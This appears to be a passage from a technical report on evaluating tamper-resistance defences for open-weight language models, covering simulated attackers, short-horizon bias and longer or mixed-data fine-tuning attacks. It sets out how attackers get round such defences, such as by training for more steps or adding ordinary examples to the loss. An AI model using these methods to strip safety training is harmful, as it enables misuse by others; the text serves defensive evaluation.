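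The last two rows show an optimiser that uses only the sign of the gradient and moves the same distance at every step. It takes 100 steps whatever h is, so the defence has no effect on it. AdamW is closer to this than to plain gradient descent, because it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. Shrinking all the gradients a hundredfold would barely slow AdamW, but shrinking only the useful part of the gradient and leaving the noise would slow it. An optimiser that divided the gradient by the curvature would need only one step. Rosati and colleagues report that three optimisers that estimate curvature or the geometry of the weights (Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon) undid earlier defences very easily.

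The result also depends on what the simulation measures. A fixed step of 0.01 lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.01 on the undefended model and 0.0001 on the defended one. A penalty on the fall in loss, like the one in Booster, would therefore be about a hundred times smaller on the defended model, even though the attacker has moved just as far.

The toy example has only one weight, one route to harm, no noise and the same curvature everywhere. It also has no measure of general ability, so the attacker cannot wreck the model. Cutting h lowers the attacker's initial loss from 0.5 to 0.005, whereas most real defences try to keep that loss high. Most importantly, the example assumes the flat surface. It shows that a defence *could* mislead its simulated attacker in this way, but in a real defence, training would have to produce that surface.

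### What the outer loop rewards

Tamirisa and colleagues' comparison of tamper-resistance losses is the most direct evidence that training can exploit a short simulation. Training to raise the attacker's own next-word loss raised it only early in the simulated attack, whereas training to raise entropy kept the attacker's loss high throughout. (The early rise lasted the first few steps according to the main text, but only the first step according to an appendix.) They describe their aim as keeping the attacker's loss flat at a high value, instead of only raising its starting point.

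One possible reason is that the defender's score is a mean over points along the path, so a very high loss at one point can make up for low losses everywhere else. Suppose a model has a loss of 160 at the first of 16 points and 2 at the other 15. Its mean loss is 11.9. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary has a loss of about 11.76 at every point. The first model gets the better score, although the attacker has recovered by the second point.

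This can't be the full explanation, because Tamirisa and colleagues capped the loss at 11.76 when they adapted MLAC to language models. With that cap, a flat path would score best, and a spike could no longer make up for low loss elsewhere on the path. Training still produced only the early obstacle. Their own explanation is that the attacker's loss can't fall while the model's predictions stay evenly spread. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the outer loop found such a model with one loss but not with the other.

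The difference also showed up in the test attacks. The adapted MLAC, with the capped loss, averaged 50.6% on the WMDP biosecurity questions after the attacks, compared with 35.2% for TAR and 70.5% for the undefended model. This isn't a clean test of the outer loss alone, because the same researchers built both versions and the adapted MLAC also had less general ability than TAR at release (49.1% against 54.7% on MMLU questions outside the restricted subject).

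An evaluator can check for this failure if the developers publish the attacker's loss at each simulated step, but not if they publish only the average over the run.

### Short-horizon bias

Even a defence that holds along the whole simulated path has only been optimised for that path. Meta-learning researchers call the resulting problem short-horizon bias. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied programs that tune a learning rate by simulating training, measuring the loss after a set number of steps and adjusting the rate to lower that loss. When the simulation was short, the programs chose rates far too small for a long run.

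The bias arises because small-batch training is noisy. The noise makes the weights bounce around in steep directions, and lowering the learning rate reduces this bouncing and therefore the loss straight away. A lower rate also slows progress in shallow directions, but this only leads to a higher loss later. On a noisy quadratic with 1,000 dimensions, a schedule tuned for the loss at step 250 reached a loss of 4.25, while one that always chose the best rate for the next step ended at 63.86.

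They found the same thing when training a small network to recognise handwritten digits. They tuned one schedule over 100 steps and another over 20,000, then trained with each for 20,000 steps. The first schedule's training loss was lower early on but ended more than a thousand times higher than the second's.

The bias arises only when there is both noise and uneven curvature. Wu and colleagues proved that for a noisy quadratic with a single weight, choosing the best learning rate one step at a time is also best in the long run. Without noise, their two schedules coincided. The toy attack above has one weight and no noise, so this bias is absent, and the attack misleads simply because the attacker needs more steps than the simulation allows.

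Wu and colleagues didn't study defences, so applying their result to defences is conjecture. The outer loop of a defence adjusts billions of weights and might favour obstacles that last only as long as the simulated attack. The closest match to their experiments is the attacker in MLAC, because the outer loop tunes its learning rate to lower the harmful loss over the simulated run. If the bias applies there, the tuned rate will be too low for a long attack, and the defence will train against a weaker opponent than it appears to. Any such effect did little harm to the defence in the experiment by Henderson and colleagues, where 16 simulated steps were enough to hold off much longer attacks.

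Wu and colleagues note that short-horizon bias is by definition not an issue when the real task is just as short, as in few-shot learning, where a model has to learn from a handful of examples. A company that runs a fine-tuning service and limits the number of steps is in a similar position, but a developer who publishes the weights cannot impose such a limit.

### What the first-order gradient ignores

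Defenders keep simulations short largely because of the cost of computing the outer update exactly. If θ₀ stands for the released weights and θ_K for the weights at the end of the attack, and the attacker uses plain gradient descent, the exact gradient is

$$\nabla_{\theta_0}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K) = (I - \eta H_0)(I - \eta H_1)\cdots(I - \eta H_{K-1})\; \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K)$$

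where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and H_k is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the attacker's loss at step k. The usual way of computing this runs backwards through the attack and needs the weights from every step. Wu and colleagues could avoid the memory cost because they were tuning only two numbers. Henderson and colleagues had a tiny model and 16 steps, and used software designed for differentiating through training loops.

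Truncated back-propagation saves computation by running the full simulation but carrying the gradient back through only the last few steps. The outer loop's gradient then reflects a late loss but not how earlier steps contributed to it. TAR goes further and treats the attacker's total change as a fixed shift, which replaces the whole product of brackets with I. This is the first-order approximation, which Tamirisa and colleagues also describe as a straight-through estimator.

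The toy attack, where each bracket becomes 1 − ηh, shows when that assumption is reasonable. Suppose the defender moves the starting point 0.1 further from the minimum, against an attacker that takes 64 steps at a rate of 0.1. The approximation predicts that the end point will also move by 0.1. On the flat surface it moves by 0.094, close to the prediction, but on the undefended surface it moves by only about 0.0001. An attack that converges ends up in almost the same place wherever it starts, so the approximation is least accurate against the attackers that matter most.

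The exact gradient also includes Hessians, which describe how the loss surface curves along the attacker's path. An update computed without them can still change that surface, but only as a side effect.

How much this weakens TAR in practice is unknown. Checking would require computing the exact gradient for a model with eight billion weights, which is the computation the approximation is meant to avoid. First-order methods have worked well in ordinary meta-learning, but this is limited reassurance because, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, ordinary meta-learning looks for a starting point close to good solutions, while TAR looks for one far from them. The approximation was still good enough to achieve the training objective, since TAR's simulated attackers had a high loss along the whole simulated path. Whether it also finds obstacles that last is an open question.

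### A precedent from image classifiers

Researchers met a similar problem with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer, and attackers usually find these changes by following gradients. Some defences cause *gradient masking*, in which the harmful changes still exist but the gradients no longer lead to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a major machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, under the same limits that the defences' developers had set.

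One of the seven closely resembles a defence trained against a simulated attacker. Thermometer encoding converts each pixel into a series of on-off values, which blocks ordinary gradients. Its developers designed an attack for it and trained the classifier against seven steps of that attack. The classifier then kept 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this result, then used a smooth approximation to get better gradients and brought accuracy down to 30%. The same kind of training without the encoding kept accuracy above 30%. Athalye and colleagues attribute the failure to training against a comparatively weak attack, which left the model unprepared for a stronger one.

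They also list warning signs of masking, two of which have fairly natural counterparts in fine-tuning, though this is an inference they didn't test. The first is that an attack with no limit on its size fails. Such an attack should always succeed, so a failure means the attack needs improving. Likewise, if a fine-tuning attack with an enormous budget fails, the evaluator should suspect the attack's settings. The second sign is that a restricted attack beats a more general one. Anyone can merge a LoRA adapter into the model's weights, so full-parameter training could in principle reach any model that an adapter attack reaches. If only the adapter attack succeeds, full-parameter training could have reached a harmful model too, but the optimiser failed to find it.

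The absence of such signs proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test, although it doesn't cover every case of masking.

The effort an attack takes matters more for fine-tuning defences than for image classifiers. Athalye and colleagues argue that if an attack takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another, the slower one is no more robust. This makes sense for image classifiers because the attacker may only change the image by a limited amount, and a robust classifier would have no adversarial examples within that limit. Fine-tuning has no such limit. A harmful version of the model always exists, and someone with enough data and computing power can reach it. Henderson and colleagues explicitly aim to increase the resources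 needed to do so. A defence that only makes the gradients less useful may therefore be valuable if it is hard to work around, but in the toy attack the workaround is to change one setting.

SpecDef, a defence proposed by Rosati and colleagues, shows that running the same simulated attack for longer wouldn't always expose the workaround. SpecDef rescales a few weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the rescaling, so the model gives the same answers but the attacker's loss surface becomes extremely steep. With enough rescaling, their ordinary fine-tuning attacks diverged at every learning rate they tried. But they also prove that an attacker who restructures the model can restore fast training, and that the work required grows linearly with the model's size.

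### The case for short simulations

A short simulation can still teach a model something general. Among defences for image classifiers, one of the two that did not rely on masking was ordinary adversarial training, which trains a classifier on examples from a strong multi-step attack. Like a simulated attacker, that training attack stood in for attacks nobody had yet tried. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the defence's claims, and it kept 47% accuracy under attack.

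In fine-tuning, the defender hopes to find a region of weights from which harmful training leads only to weights that are useless to the attacker. Henderson and colleagues picture the blocked model near a poor local optimum, a point where the harmful loss is high but every small step makes it higher. An attacker stuck there after 50 steps would still be stuck after 5,000, so a short simulation would be enough. They concede that an attacker could escape by resetting parts of the network, but would lose some of the pretraining. Rosati and colleagues are more sceptical. They cite theoretical work suggesting that such bad optima are rare in deep networks and computationally intractable to find, and that noisy training methods can escape them. The MLAC results fit Henderson and colleagues' picture, but they come from a tiny model and don't establish that it was stuck in a local optimum.

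Tamirisa and colleagues argue that TAR generalises well past its 64-step horizon, since the attacker's loss never fell below 7 in one 1,000-step attack. They also trained versions with horizons of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and found that longer simulations produced higher and longer plateaus in the loss. They welcome this result because it means a defender can increase resistance by using more computing power. But it is also evidence against the idea that a short simulation is enough, since simulating 64 steps would have added little if eight had taught the model a fully general resistance.

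It is also unclear what the general property is. It isn't resistance to all training, because fine-tuning on economics texts raised the biosecurity model's score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. That run used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the lower rate in the simulated attacks. In the 1,000-step attack, entropy stayed close to its maximum for about 200 steps, roughly three times the horizon. The loss stayed high after that, so something other than maximum entropy must have kept it high. One possible cause is damage to the model. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR keeps hazardous knowledge low after an attack, general ability is also low. They consider this acceptable because preserving general ability is the attacker's problem, but an attacker who finds gentler settings may be able to preserve it.

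## Extending the attack beyond the simulated number of steps

The simplest way to test whether a defence works only against attacks as short as the simulated one is to run the same attack for longer. The evaluator keeps the simulated attacker's data, loss, optimiser and learning rate, and changes only the number of steps. If the defence then fails, the attacker needed only more training time to break it. The evaluator can plot the model's harmfulness and general ability against the number of steps to show how much training the attack requires.

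### Doubling the steps

The check comes from research on image classifiers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises plotting an attack's success rate against its number of iterations and checking that doubling the iterations does not raise the success rate. If it does, the attack had not finished, and the defence looked stronger than it was. Zloczower and colleagues cite the same paper's observation that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

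Doubling the number of attack steps tests something slightly different in fine-tuning than in image classification. An attack on an image classifier has a fixed limit on how far it may change the image, so extra iterations only search the same space more thoroughly. A longer fine-tuning attack also moves the weights further. If harm rises after a doubling, the shorter test may still have been run correctly, and the evaluator has learned how much harm the extra steps add. The rise also doesn't refute a claim that was limited to the shorter attack. Carlini and colleagues similarly consider attacks that go beyond a defence's stated limits to be useful research, but not a break of the defence.

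For a defence with horizon K, the procedure is as follows:

1. Attack the undefended reference. If it doesn't become harmful, something is wrong with the attack, and its failure against the defended model would mean nothing.
2. Attack the defended model for K steps, then 2K, 4K and so on, with the same settings.
3. Measure harmfulness and general ability at every length, for both models.
4. Stop when the defended model is about as harmful as the reference, when harm has risen and then levelled off, or when the budget runs out. Report which of these happened.

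Extending the attack takes little compute. Seven separate runs, starting at the 64 steps TAR simulates and doubling up to 4,096, take 8,128 steps in total, less than twice as many as the longest run alone.

The rule requires harm to have risen first because TAR can hold the attacker's loss flat for hundreds of steps. An evaluator who stopped at the first doubling that made no difference would probably stop at 128 steps. If harm never rises, the test ends only when the budget runs out, and the result is "no failure found up to this length". Carlini and colleagues similarly say that an evaluator should increase the size of the change to an image until the attack always succeeds.

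Harm can also fall again late in an attack. Since an attacker can keep the model from any point in the run, the evaluator should record the worst usable checkpoint so far. If H(j) is harmfulness after j steps, C(j) is general ability and c is the capability floor, this is

$$H^{*}(k) = \max_{\,j \le k,\;\; C(j) \ge c} H(j)$$

If safety is one minus harmfulness, then 1 − H\*(k) is an upper limit on the robustness R for a budget that covers k steps. Unlike the raw curve, H\* never falls as the attack gets longer.

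If the undefended model's curve reaches a given level of harm after k₀ steps and the defended model's after k₁, the defence has multiplied the number of steps the attacker needs by k₁/k₀. In Rosati and colleagues' relearning experiment, the attack at the higher learning rate took about 126 steps against TAR and about 30 against the undefended model, a factor of roughly four. This ratio is more informative than the step count alone because it separates the defence's contribution from the difficulty of the task.

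Saving checkpoints from one long run takes less compute than training separately for each length, but it distorts the curve of attack progress against training length if the learning rate changes during the run. In Zloczower and colleagues' attack, the learning rate rises for the first 337 of 3,375 steps and then falls along a cosine schedule. The sum of the learning rates across steps roughly indicates how far the weights could have moved. By that measure, the checkpoint at step 70 has had only about as much training as seven steps at the full rate, so almost any model would look resistant there. The last third of the run contributes only about 7% of the total, assuming the rate falls to zero, so the progress curve would tend to flatten even if the attack could still make progress.

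Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and warn that their early checkpoints don't show how little training an attacker with a shorter schedule would need. An evaluator can avoid both problems by giving each attack length its own schedule, or by holding the learning rate constant after a short warmup so that every checkpoint is a complete attack of that length.

### How far TAR held past its horizon

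TAR provides the best evidence that resistance can last for more steps than were simulated. After training the biosecurity model against 64-step attacks, Tamirisa and colleagues attacked it for 1,000 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁵, one of the learning rates used in the simulation. The attacker's loss levelled off after about 200 steps and stayed above 7 to the end. They ran the same attack on a model defended with LLMU, an unlearning method that doesn't simulate an attacker. The loss dropped in under 20 steps to the range in which a model recovers its hazardous knowledge, so the attack works and TAR must be what stopped it.

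A loss of 7 is very high. It means the model typically gives the correct next word a probability of about 1 in 1,100, compared with 1 in 128,256 if it guessed evenly over the whole vocabulary. A model that predicts biology text this badly probably can't write any. But the loss on hazardous text can't show whether the attacker has a working model that lacks the knowledge or a broken model.

In the second experiment, Tamirisa and colleagues ran a 1,000-step attack on versions of TAR trained with K set to 8, 16, 32 and 64. The loss plateau lasted longer with each increase in K, so an evaluator should expect the resistance to fail eventually, after a number of steps that depends on K.

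It is somewhat unclear which attack this experiment used. The paper describes it as training on held-out hazardous text and calls it Adversary 8, but in the paper's list of test attacks, Adversary 8 trains on hazardous text for the first 40% of the steps and on retain-set text for the rest. If the list is right, only 400 of the 1,000 steps used hazardous text, and the experiment is a weaker test of attack length than it seems.

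Repeats of the 1,000-step attack with the data in different orders agreed only for the first 500 steps, so the resistance dependably extends to about eight times the horizon. Henderson and colleagues' tiny MLAC model resisted attacks more than 60 times as long as its horizon. Because these results differ so much, an evaluator can't predict when a defence will fail by multiplying the horizon in a paper by a standard factor.

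### Six defences over 3,375 steps

Zloczower and colleagues ran the broadest test of longer training. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four chat models with seven or eight billion weights each (Zephyr-7B-β, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-2-7B-chat). They attacked each defended model at three peak learning rates, which makes 72 runs, and attacked the four undefended models in the same way. Each run had 21 checkpoints, each at roughly one and a half times the step count of the one before.

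In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. The four examples below, all at the highest learning rate, show how much the runs differed.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness during the attack | Capability, release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 at release, 0.393 at the end | 0.451 to 0.537 |
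| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 at release, 0.521 at the end | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peak of 0.363, 0.241 at the end | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

The attack succeeded in the Vaccine run, where the model became harmful and also got better at the capability questions. The VAA run on Qwen3 left the model useless, with a capability score of 0.255, about what guessing would earn on the four-choice questions that make up most of the test. Whether this attack succeeded at any point depends on how much ability the model still had when its harmfulness peaked.

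Only VAA on Zephyr stayed safe at every checkpoint and all three rates. Harm never rose, so under the stopping rule above, the test ended when the budget ran out. But the defence had already weakened the model considerably before the attack, and StrongREJECT gives vague answers low scores, so some of the low harmfulness may be because the model can't write more specific answers. This is only a guess, but it is more plausible because Qwen3 also lost capability under VAA.

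The figure of 72 out of 72 is weaker evidence than it sounds. It counts a rise of 0.022 the same as a rise of 0.520, and the runs are far from independent because they share one dataset, one training objective and one random seed. Comparison with the undefended model is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest rate, all six defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one, so by then the defences made almost no difference to harmfulness.

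Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most of these defences delay the attack instead of preventing it. The delay may often have been short, since they also report that in most defended runs harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. In those runs, an attacker would not have needed the full 3,375 steps, and an evaluator with a smaller budget could have found many of the same failures.

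Despite its many runs, the study provides limited evidence about simulated attackers. Only two of the defences it tested, Booster and CTRAP, simulate an attack, and both simulate a single step. On Llama-3.1 they ended up no better than the four defences that don't simulate an attack. This is evidence against one-step simulation, but it provides little evidence about a 64-step simulation like TAR's, which the study did not test.

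Other limits affect how far the results generalise. The attack varied the length of training but not the number of distinct examples, since the second and third passes repeated the same 9,000 pairs in the same order. The capability test had only 600 questions, and Zloczower and colleagues had already used them to choose the settings of four of the defences, so the capability scores at release may be slightly too high. They also tested an adaptation of SAM-unlearning, retrained to prevent harmful answers, whereas the original method removes hazardous knowledge.

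### How long is a long attack?

Researchers disagree widely about how long a test should be. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the longest attack in each of ten earlier studies that tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge by fine-tuning models with at least a billion weights. Four of the ten never went beyond 20 steps, and the longest attack ran for 3,000. The paper gives 500 steps for TAR, the usual length of TAR's test attacks, although Tamirisa and colleagues also ran the 1,000-step attacks described above. Researchers chose these lengths, and a successful attack may have needed far fewer steps.

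Comparing attacks by step count alone can also rank them in the wrong order. The 3,000-step attack used one example per step, so it used fewer examples than a single simulated attack in TAR. The table compares the attacks by both steps and examples, counting an example each time the attacker uses it.

| Attack | Steps | Examples per step | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR's simulated attack | 64 | 64 | 4,096 |
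| TAR's usual test attack | 500 | 64 | 32,000 |
| Zloczower and colleagues | 3,375 | 8 | 27,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

The attack that Zloczower and colleagues ran has almost seven times as many steps as TAR's usual test attack, but uses slightly fewer examples. Both numbers matter, because the number of steps limits how far an optimiser like AdamW can move the weights, while the number of examples limits what the attacker can teach the model and largely determines how much computing the attack needs. An evaluator who extends an attack should therefore keep the batch size fixed, and report both numbers when comparing with other work.

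### A defence without a simulated attacker

O'Brien and colleagues used their 10,000-step attack to test a different kind of defence, which removes text about dangerous biology from the training data before the model is trained. This defence has no simulated number of steps for a longer attack to exceed, so it is a useful comparison for defences that simulate an attacker.

They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stronger version of the filter discarded documents that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 biology terms. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. A weaker version used a trained classifier in the final phase to keep some of the documents that the list had flagged.

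O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models what they had missed. They attacked each model four times, twice with full-parameter training and twice with LoRA. Each attack made two passes through a collection of biology papers that accompanies WMDP, 305 million tokens in all, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The filtered models resisted for the full 10,000 steps, which they reported was more than ten times as long as the defences applied after training had lasted. Those defences were circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's activations on harmful text, and a variant that also trains against disturbed activations. They left out TAR because they considered it delicate and thought it needed a lot of compute, so neither of the two longest attacks in the table tested it.

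Their explanation is that other defences hide knowledge that the model still has, whereas a filtered model never learned it. Fine-tuning can uncover hidden knowledge quickly, but teaching a model a subject from the beginning takes much longer.

However, an attack would have needed to raise the score by only about nine points to undo the filter's effect on their test. Before any attack, the filtered models scored about 34% on a stricter version of the WMDP biosecurity questions, and the unfiltered model scored 43%. The stricter version leaves out questions that three other models could all answer from the choices alone. On the original set, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a rising score there may partly reflect better guessing. An evaluator plotting WMDP scores against the resources an attack requires should use the stricter questions, or a test without answer choices, alongside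 the original.

Filtering also failed in two other tests. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then gave them a passage containing the answer, none of their defences held, including filtering combined with circuit breaking. In the second test, which measured willingness to answer harmful requests, they took a smaller model that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic text and fine-tuned it on harmful answers for 1,218 steps. It was only slightly more resistant than its unfiltered counterpart. They suggest that filtering works for behaviour that needs precise knowledge, but does little when the attacker only has to change how the model responds. So filtering can't readily replace the refusal defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested.

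### What a longer simulation would cost the defender

If resistance grows with the horizon, a defender could try to solve the problem by simulating longer attacks. The cost is easy to estimate, because each of the N outer updates needs a fresh attack of K steps:

$$\text{simulated steps} = N \times K$$

With TAR's 750 outer updates and K = 64, the defender simulates 48,000 attack steps. To match the 3,375-step attack, the defender would have to simulate 750 × 3,375 steps, or about 2.5 million. The attacker runs the attack only once, so each step they add requires the defender to simulate 750 more.

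The true ratio may be more favourable to the defender, because TAR resists attacks longer than those it simulates. If it always resisted attacks eight times as long, the defender could prepare for 3,375 steps with K at about 420, or about 316,000 simulated steps in total. But the factor of eight comes from a single value of K, and Tamirisa and colleagues did not show that it holds as K grows.

Even 2.5 million steps would be feasible for a large developer. If every sample holds 256 tokens, the limit Tamirisa and colleagues used for some of their biology text, the simulated attacks would process about 41 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion to train each of their models. The defender would also have to compute the tamper-resistance loss at points along every attack, which would take more computation. An attacker who sees the published horizon could still run 10,000 steps,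 and the defender would have needed 7.5 million simulated steps to prepare for that.

Paying for a longer simulation might not improve the defence, either. In the toy attack, TAR's approximate gradient became less accurate as the attack converged, so a simulation long enough to reach convergence might give the outer loop a less accurate gradient than a short one would.

Simulating long attacks only occasionally would take less compute. If 15 of the 750 outer updates used 3,375 steps and the rest used 64, the total would be about 98,000 steps, roughly twice TAR's present total. None of the experiments above shows whether so few long attacks would be enough to change how the model behaves after step 500.

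## Changing the attacker's data and objective

Training for longer takes the attacker further along the same kind of path, while changing the data or the loss leads to a different path, where the defender may never have measured the model. A defence can therefore hold for several times its horizon and still fail against an attack of the same length that mixes in some ordinary text.

### How data and loss set the path

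Different examples or a different loss change the gradient the attacker follows, so the attack can diverge from the simulated paths at the first step. TAR's outer loop raises entropy only at points its simulated attacks reach, so any resistance elsewhere has to come from generalisation.

The order of the data matters too, even if the examples are the same. Suppose the attacker takes one step on a hazardous batch, with gradient g_h and Hessian H_h, and one on an ordinary batch, with gradient g_c and Hessian H_c. Swapping the two steps changes the final weights by approximately

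$$\theta_{h \to c} - \theta_{c \to h} \;\approx\; \eta^2\,\big(H_c\, g_h - H_h\, g_c\big)$$

For a single pair of steps, this difference is tiny, because η is small and the formula squares it. It can add up over hundreds of steps, especially if the attacker runs all the hazardous steps in one block, because the next block then starts far from the released weights. Changing the data itself is a larger departure, and Zloczower and colleagues list it among the changes Qi and colleagues used to overturn earlier conclusions about RepNoise and TAR.

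### TAR's two-phase attack

While building TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues found that early versions failed against an attack that trained on hazardous text in one phase and ordinary text in the other. They then added a 64-step two-phase attacker to the simulation and compared the biosecurity model with and without this addition.

| Simulated attackers | WMDP accuracy after two-phase attacks | Average over all 26 test attacks |
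|---|---|---|
| Hazardous text only | 58.7% | 44.9% |
| Hazardous text only, plus two-phase | 29.7% | 35.2% |

Without the patch, the two-phase attacks recovered about three quarters of the undefended model's margin over guessing. With it, they recovered about a tenth.

The patch seems to have helped against other attacks as well. If the overall average gives all 26 attacks equal weight, the two-phase attacks account for only 2.2 points of its 9.7-point fall, and average accuracy after the other 24 dropped from about 43.8% to 35.7%. This suggests that a defender can gain some general resistance by simulating a wider range of attacks. However, Tamirisa and colleagues don't report the unpatched model's general ability in this comparison, so part of the gain may have come from weakening the model.

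It is unclear how far the patch generalised to new two-phase attacks, because the paper is inconsistent about the order of the phases in the test attacks. The simulated attacker trains on ordinary text first. The list of test attacks puts hazardous text first, for 200 of the 500 steps, which would mean that simulating one order protected the model against the reverse order at nearly eight times the length. But the description of the patching result says the test attacks put ordinary text first. That would mean the patch protected the model against a longer version of the simulated attack, which is less impressive.

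(The numbering doesn't settle the question. The patching result refers to attacks 8 and 9, but the list gives the two-phase attacks as 7 and 8, and attack 9 uses only hazardous text with a different optimiser. Anyone relying on the result should check the code.)

Training on ordinary text either before or after the hazardous data could plausibly defeat a defence that had simulated only hazardous training. Training on ordinary text first moves the weights, so the hazardous phase starts from a different point. Training on it afterwards might repair damage from the hazardous phase, so that the model can use what it has learned. Tamirisa and colleagues don't test these explanations.

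The experiment shows that developers can patch a defence without lengthening the simulation. Patching is limited, however, because they could add this attacker only once they knew about it. The 29.7% therefore measures resistance to a known attack. The 58.7% is probably a better guide to resistance against an attack that nobody has tried yet, because it was measured before the developers had simulated anything similar.

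### Unfamiliar harmful data

An attacker can also keep the loss and use a different source of harmful examples. The test attacks on TAR's refusal model kept the loss but replaced the simulated attacks' preference data with 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. After five such attacks, the average HarmBench attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the same model without TAR. This benefit was small, and TAR had made the model easier to jailbreak before any fine-tuning (31.4% compared with 14.7%). The weak result may not be due only to the new data, because the test attacks also ran for about 170 or 340 steps, well past the 64-step horizon.

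Wang, Zhu and Wang (*Self-Destructive Language Models*, 2025) ran a cleaner test on SEAM, their defence based on opposing gradients. They trained it on seven of the BeaverTails harm categories and attacked it with examples from the other seven. At the lowest learning rate, the model's harmfulness score rose to 11.7%, compared with 2.6% when the defence had trained on all the categories and 27.1% for the undefended model. The SEAM model's average score on four benchmarks hardly changed, from 50.9% at release to 49.7% after the attack.

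Wang and colleagues consider a model compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% and its ability exceeds 30%. This attack succeeded by that criterion, although they describe SEAM as effective in the test. At the three highest learning rates, the model lost much of its ability and produced no measurable harm, as they intended.

### Defences meant to ruin the model

SEAM, SDD and CTRAP all try to make harmful fine-tuning destroy general ability. Testing them with harmful examples alone can make them look stronger than they are, because nothing in the attacker's loss tries to preserve that ability. If the model collapses, the evaluator has learned that a careless attacker would fail. A more careful one would train on ordinary examples too, by lowering a combined loss

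$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = \mathcal{L}_h + \mu\, \mathcal{L}_c$$

where 𝓛_h is the loss on harmful examples, 𝓛_c is the loss on ordinary ones and μ sets how much the ordinary examples count.

**SDD.** The case for SDD depends heavily on the attacker leaving ordinary examples out. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, paired about 8,000 harmful prompts with good answers to unrelated questions. In one of their examples, a request for help with cyberbullying gets a short biography of J.K. Rowling. They model the attacker as trying to raise the probability that a harmful answer y_c beats the unrelated answer y_o:

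$$p(y_c \succ y_o \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_c)}}{e^{r(x, y_c)} + e^{r(x, y_o)}}$$

where x is the prompt and r scores an answer. Raising this probability makes the unrelated answer less likely. Since that answer is good writing, Chen and colleagues argue, the attacker damages the model's ability to write well in general.

But x is always a harmful prompt in this formula, so it doesn't establish that the Rowling biography becomes less likely when somebody asks for one. An attacker who trains on ordinary questions would also directly counteract any such effect. Chen and colleagues' theorem shows that general ability can fall if the attacker's ideal model has learned fewer features useful for general tasks, and more misleading ones, than the released model. They interpret this condition to mean that the attacker's data is worse for general tasks than the data used for alignment. Adding good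 ordinary data could make the condition false.

In the main SDD experiments, the malicious attack used only harmful examples. After training on 100 of them, the undefended Llama-2-7B-chat gave answers with the highest harm rating to 80.0% of test prompts, while the SDD model gave none. Malicious fine-tuning cut the SDD model's MMLU score from 47.0% to 29.3%, whereas fine-tuning it only on ordinary conversations raised the score from 47.0% to 49.1%. These experiments did not combine the two kinds of data. The MMLU comparison leaves out the undefended model after the same attack, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to SDD and how much to the attack settings.

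**SEAM.** A short calculation shows why opposing gradients may not stop an attacker who uses the combined loss. For a small step of size η, the two losses change by

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_h \approx -\eta\,\big(\lVert g_h \rVert^2 + \mu\, g_h \cdot g_c\big), \qquad \Delta \mathcal{L}_c \approx -\eta\,\big(\mu \lVert g_c \rVert^2 + g_h \cdot g_c\big)$$

The table gives the changes, in units of η, for two opposing gradients of length 1 with a cosine of −0.5 between them (an angle of 120 degrees).

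| Weight on ordinary examples, μ | Change in harmful loss | Change in ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (harmful-only) | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.5 |

The harmful-only attack damages the model, as SEAM intends. With μ between 0.5 and 2, both losses fall. In general, if the cosine between the gradients is −s and the harmful gradient is ρ times as long as the ordinary one, both losses fall when sρ < μ < ρ/s. That range disappears only when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Wang and colleagues report angles above 90 degrees in a two-dimensional projection, which doesn't show that the gradients are exactly opposite.

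This calculation covers only one step of plain gradient descent. The gradients change as the weights move, so the attacker might still get stuck before the model becomes both harmful and capable, and an evaluator has to run the attack to find out.

Wang and colleagues ran two attacks of this kind on Llama-2-7B. In one, they added the loss on ordinary examples with a weight of up to 0.20. In the other, they mixed harmful examples into an ordinary dataset, up to 20% of the total. The table gives the results at the highest settings, all with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

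| Attack | SEAM: harmfulness, ability | Undefended: harmfulness, ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8%, 50.9% | 5.0%, 51.6% |
| Harmful examples only | 3.1%, 42.7% | 77.5%, 50.6% |
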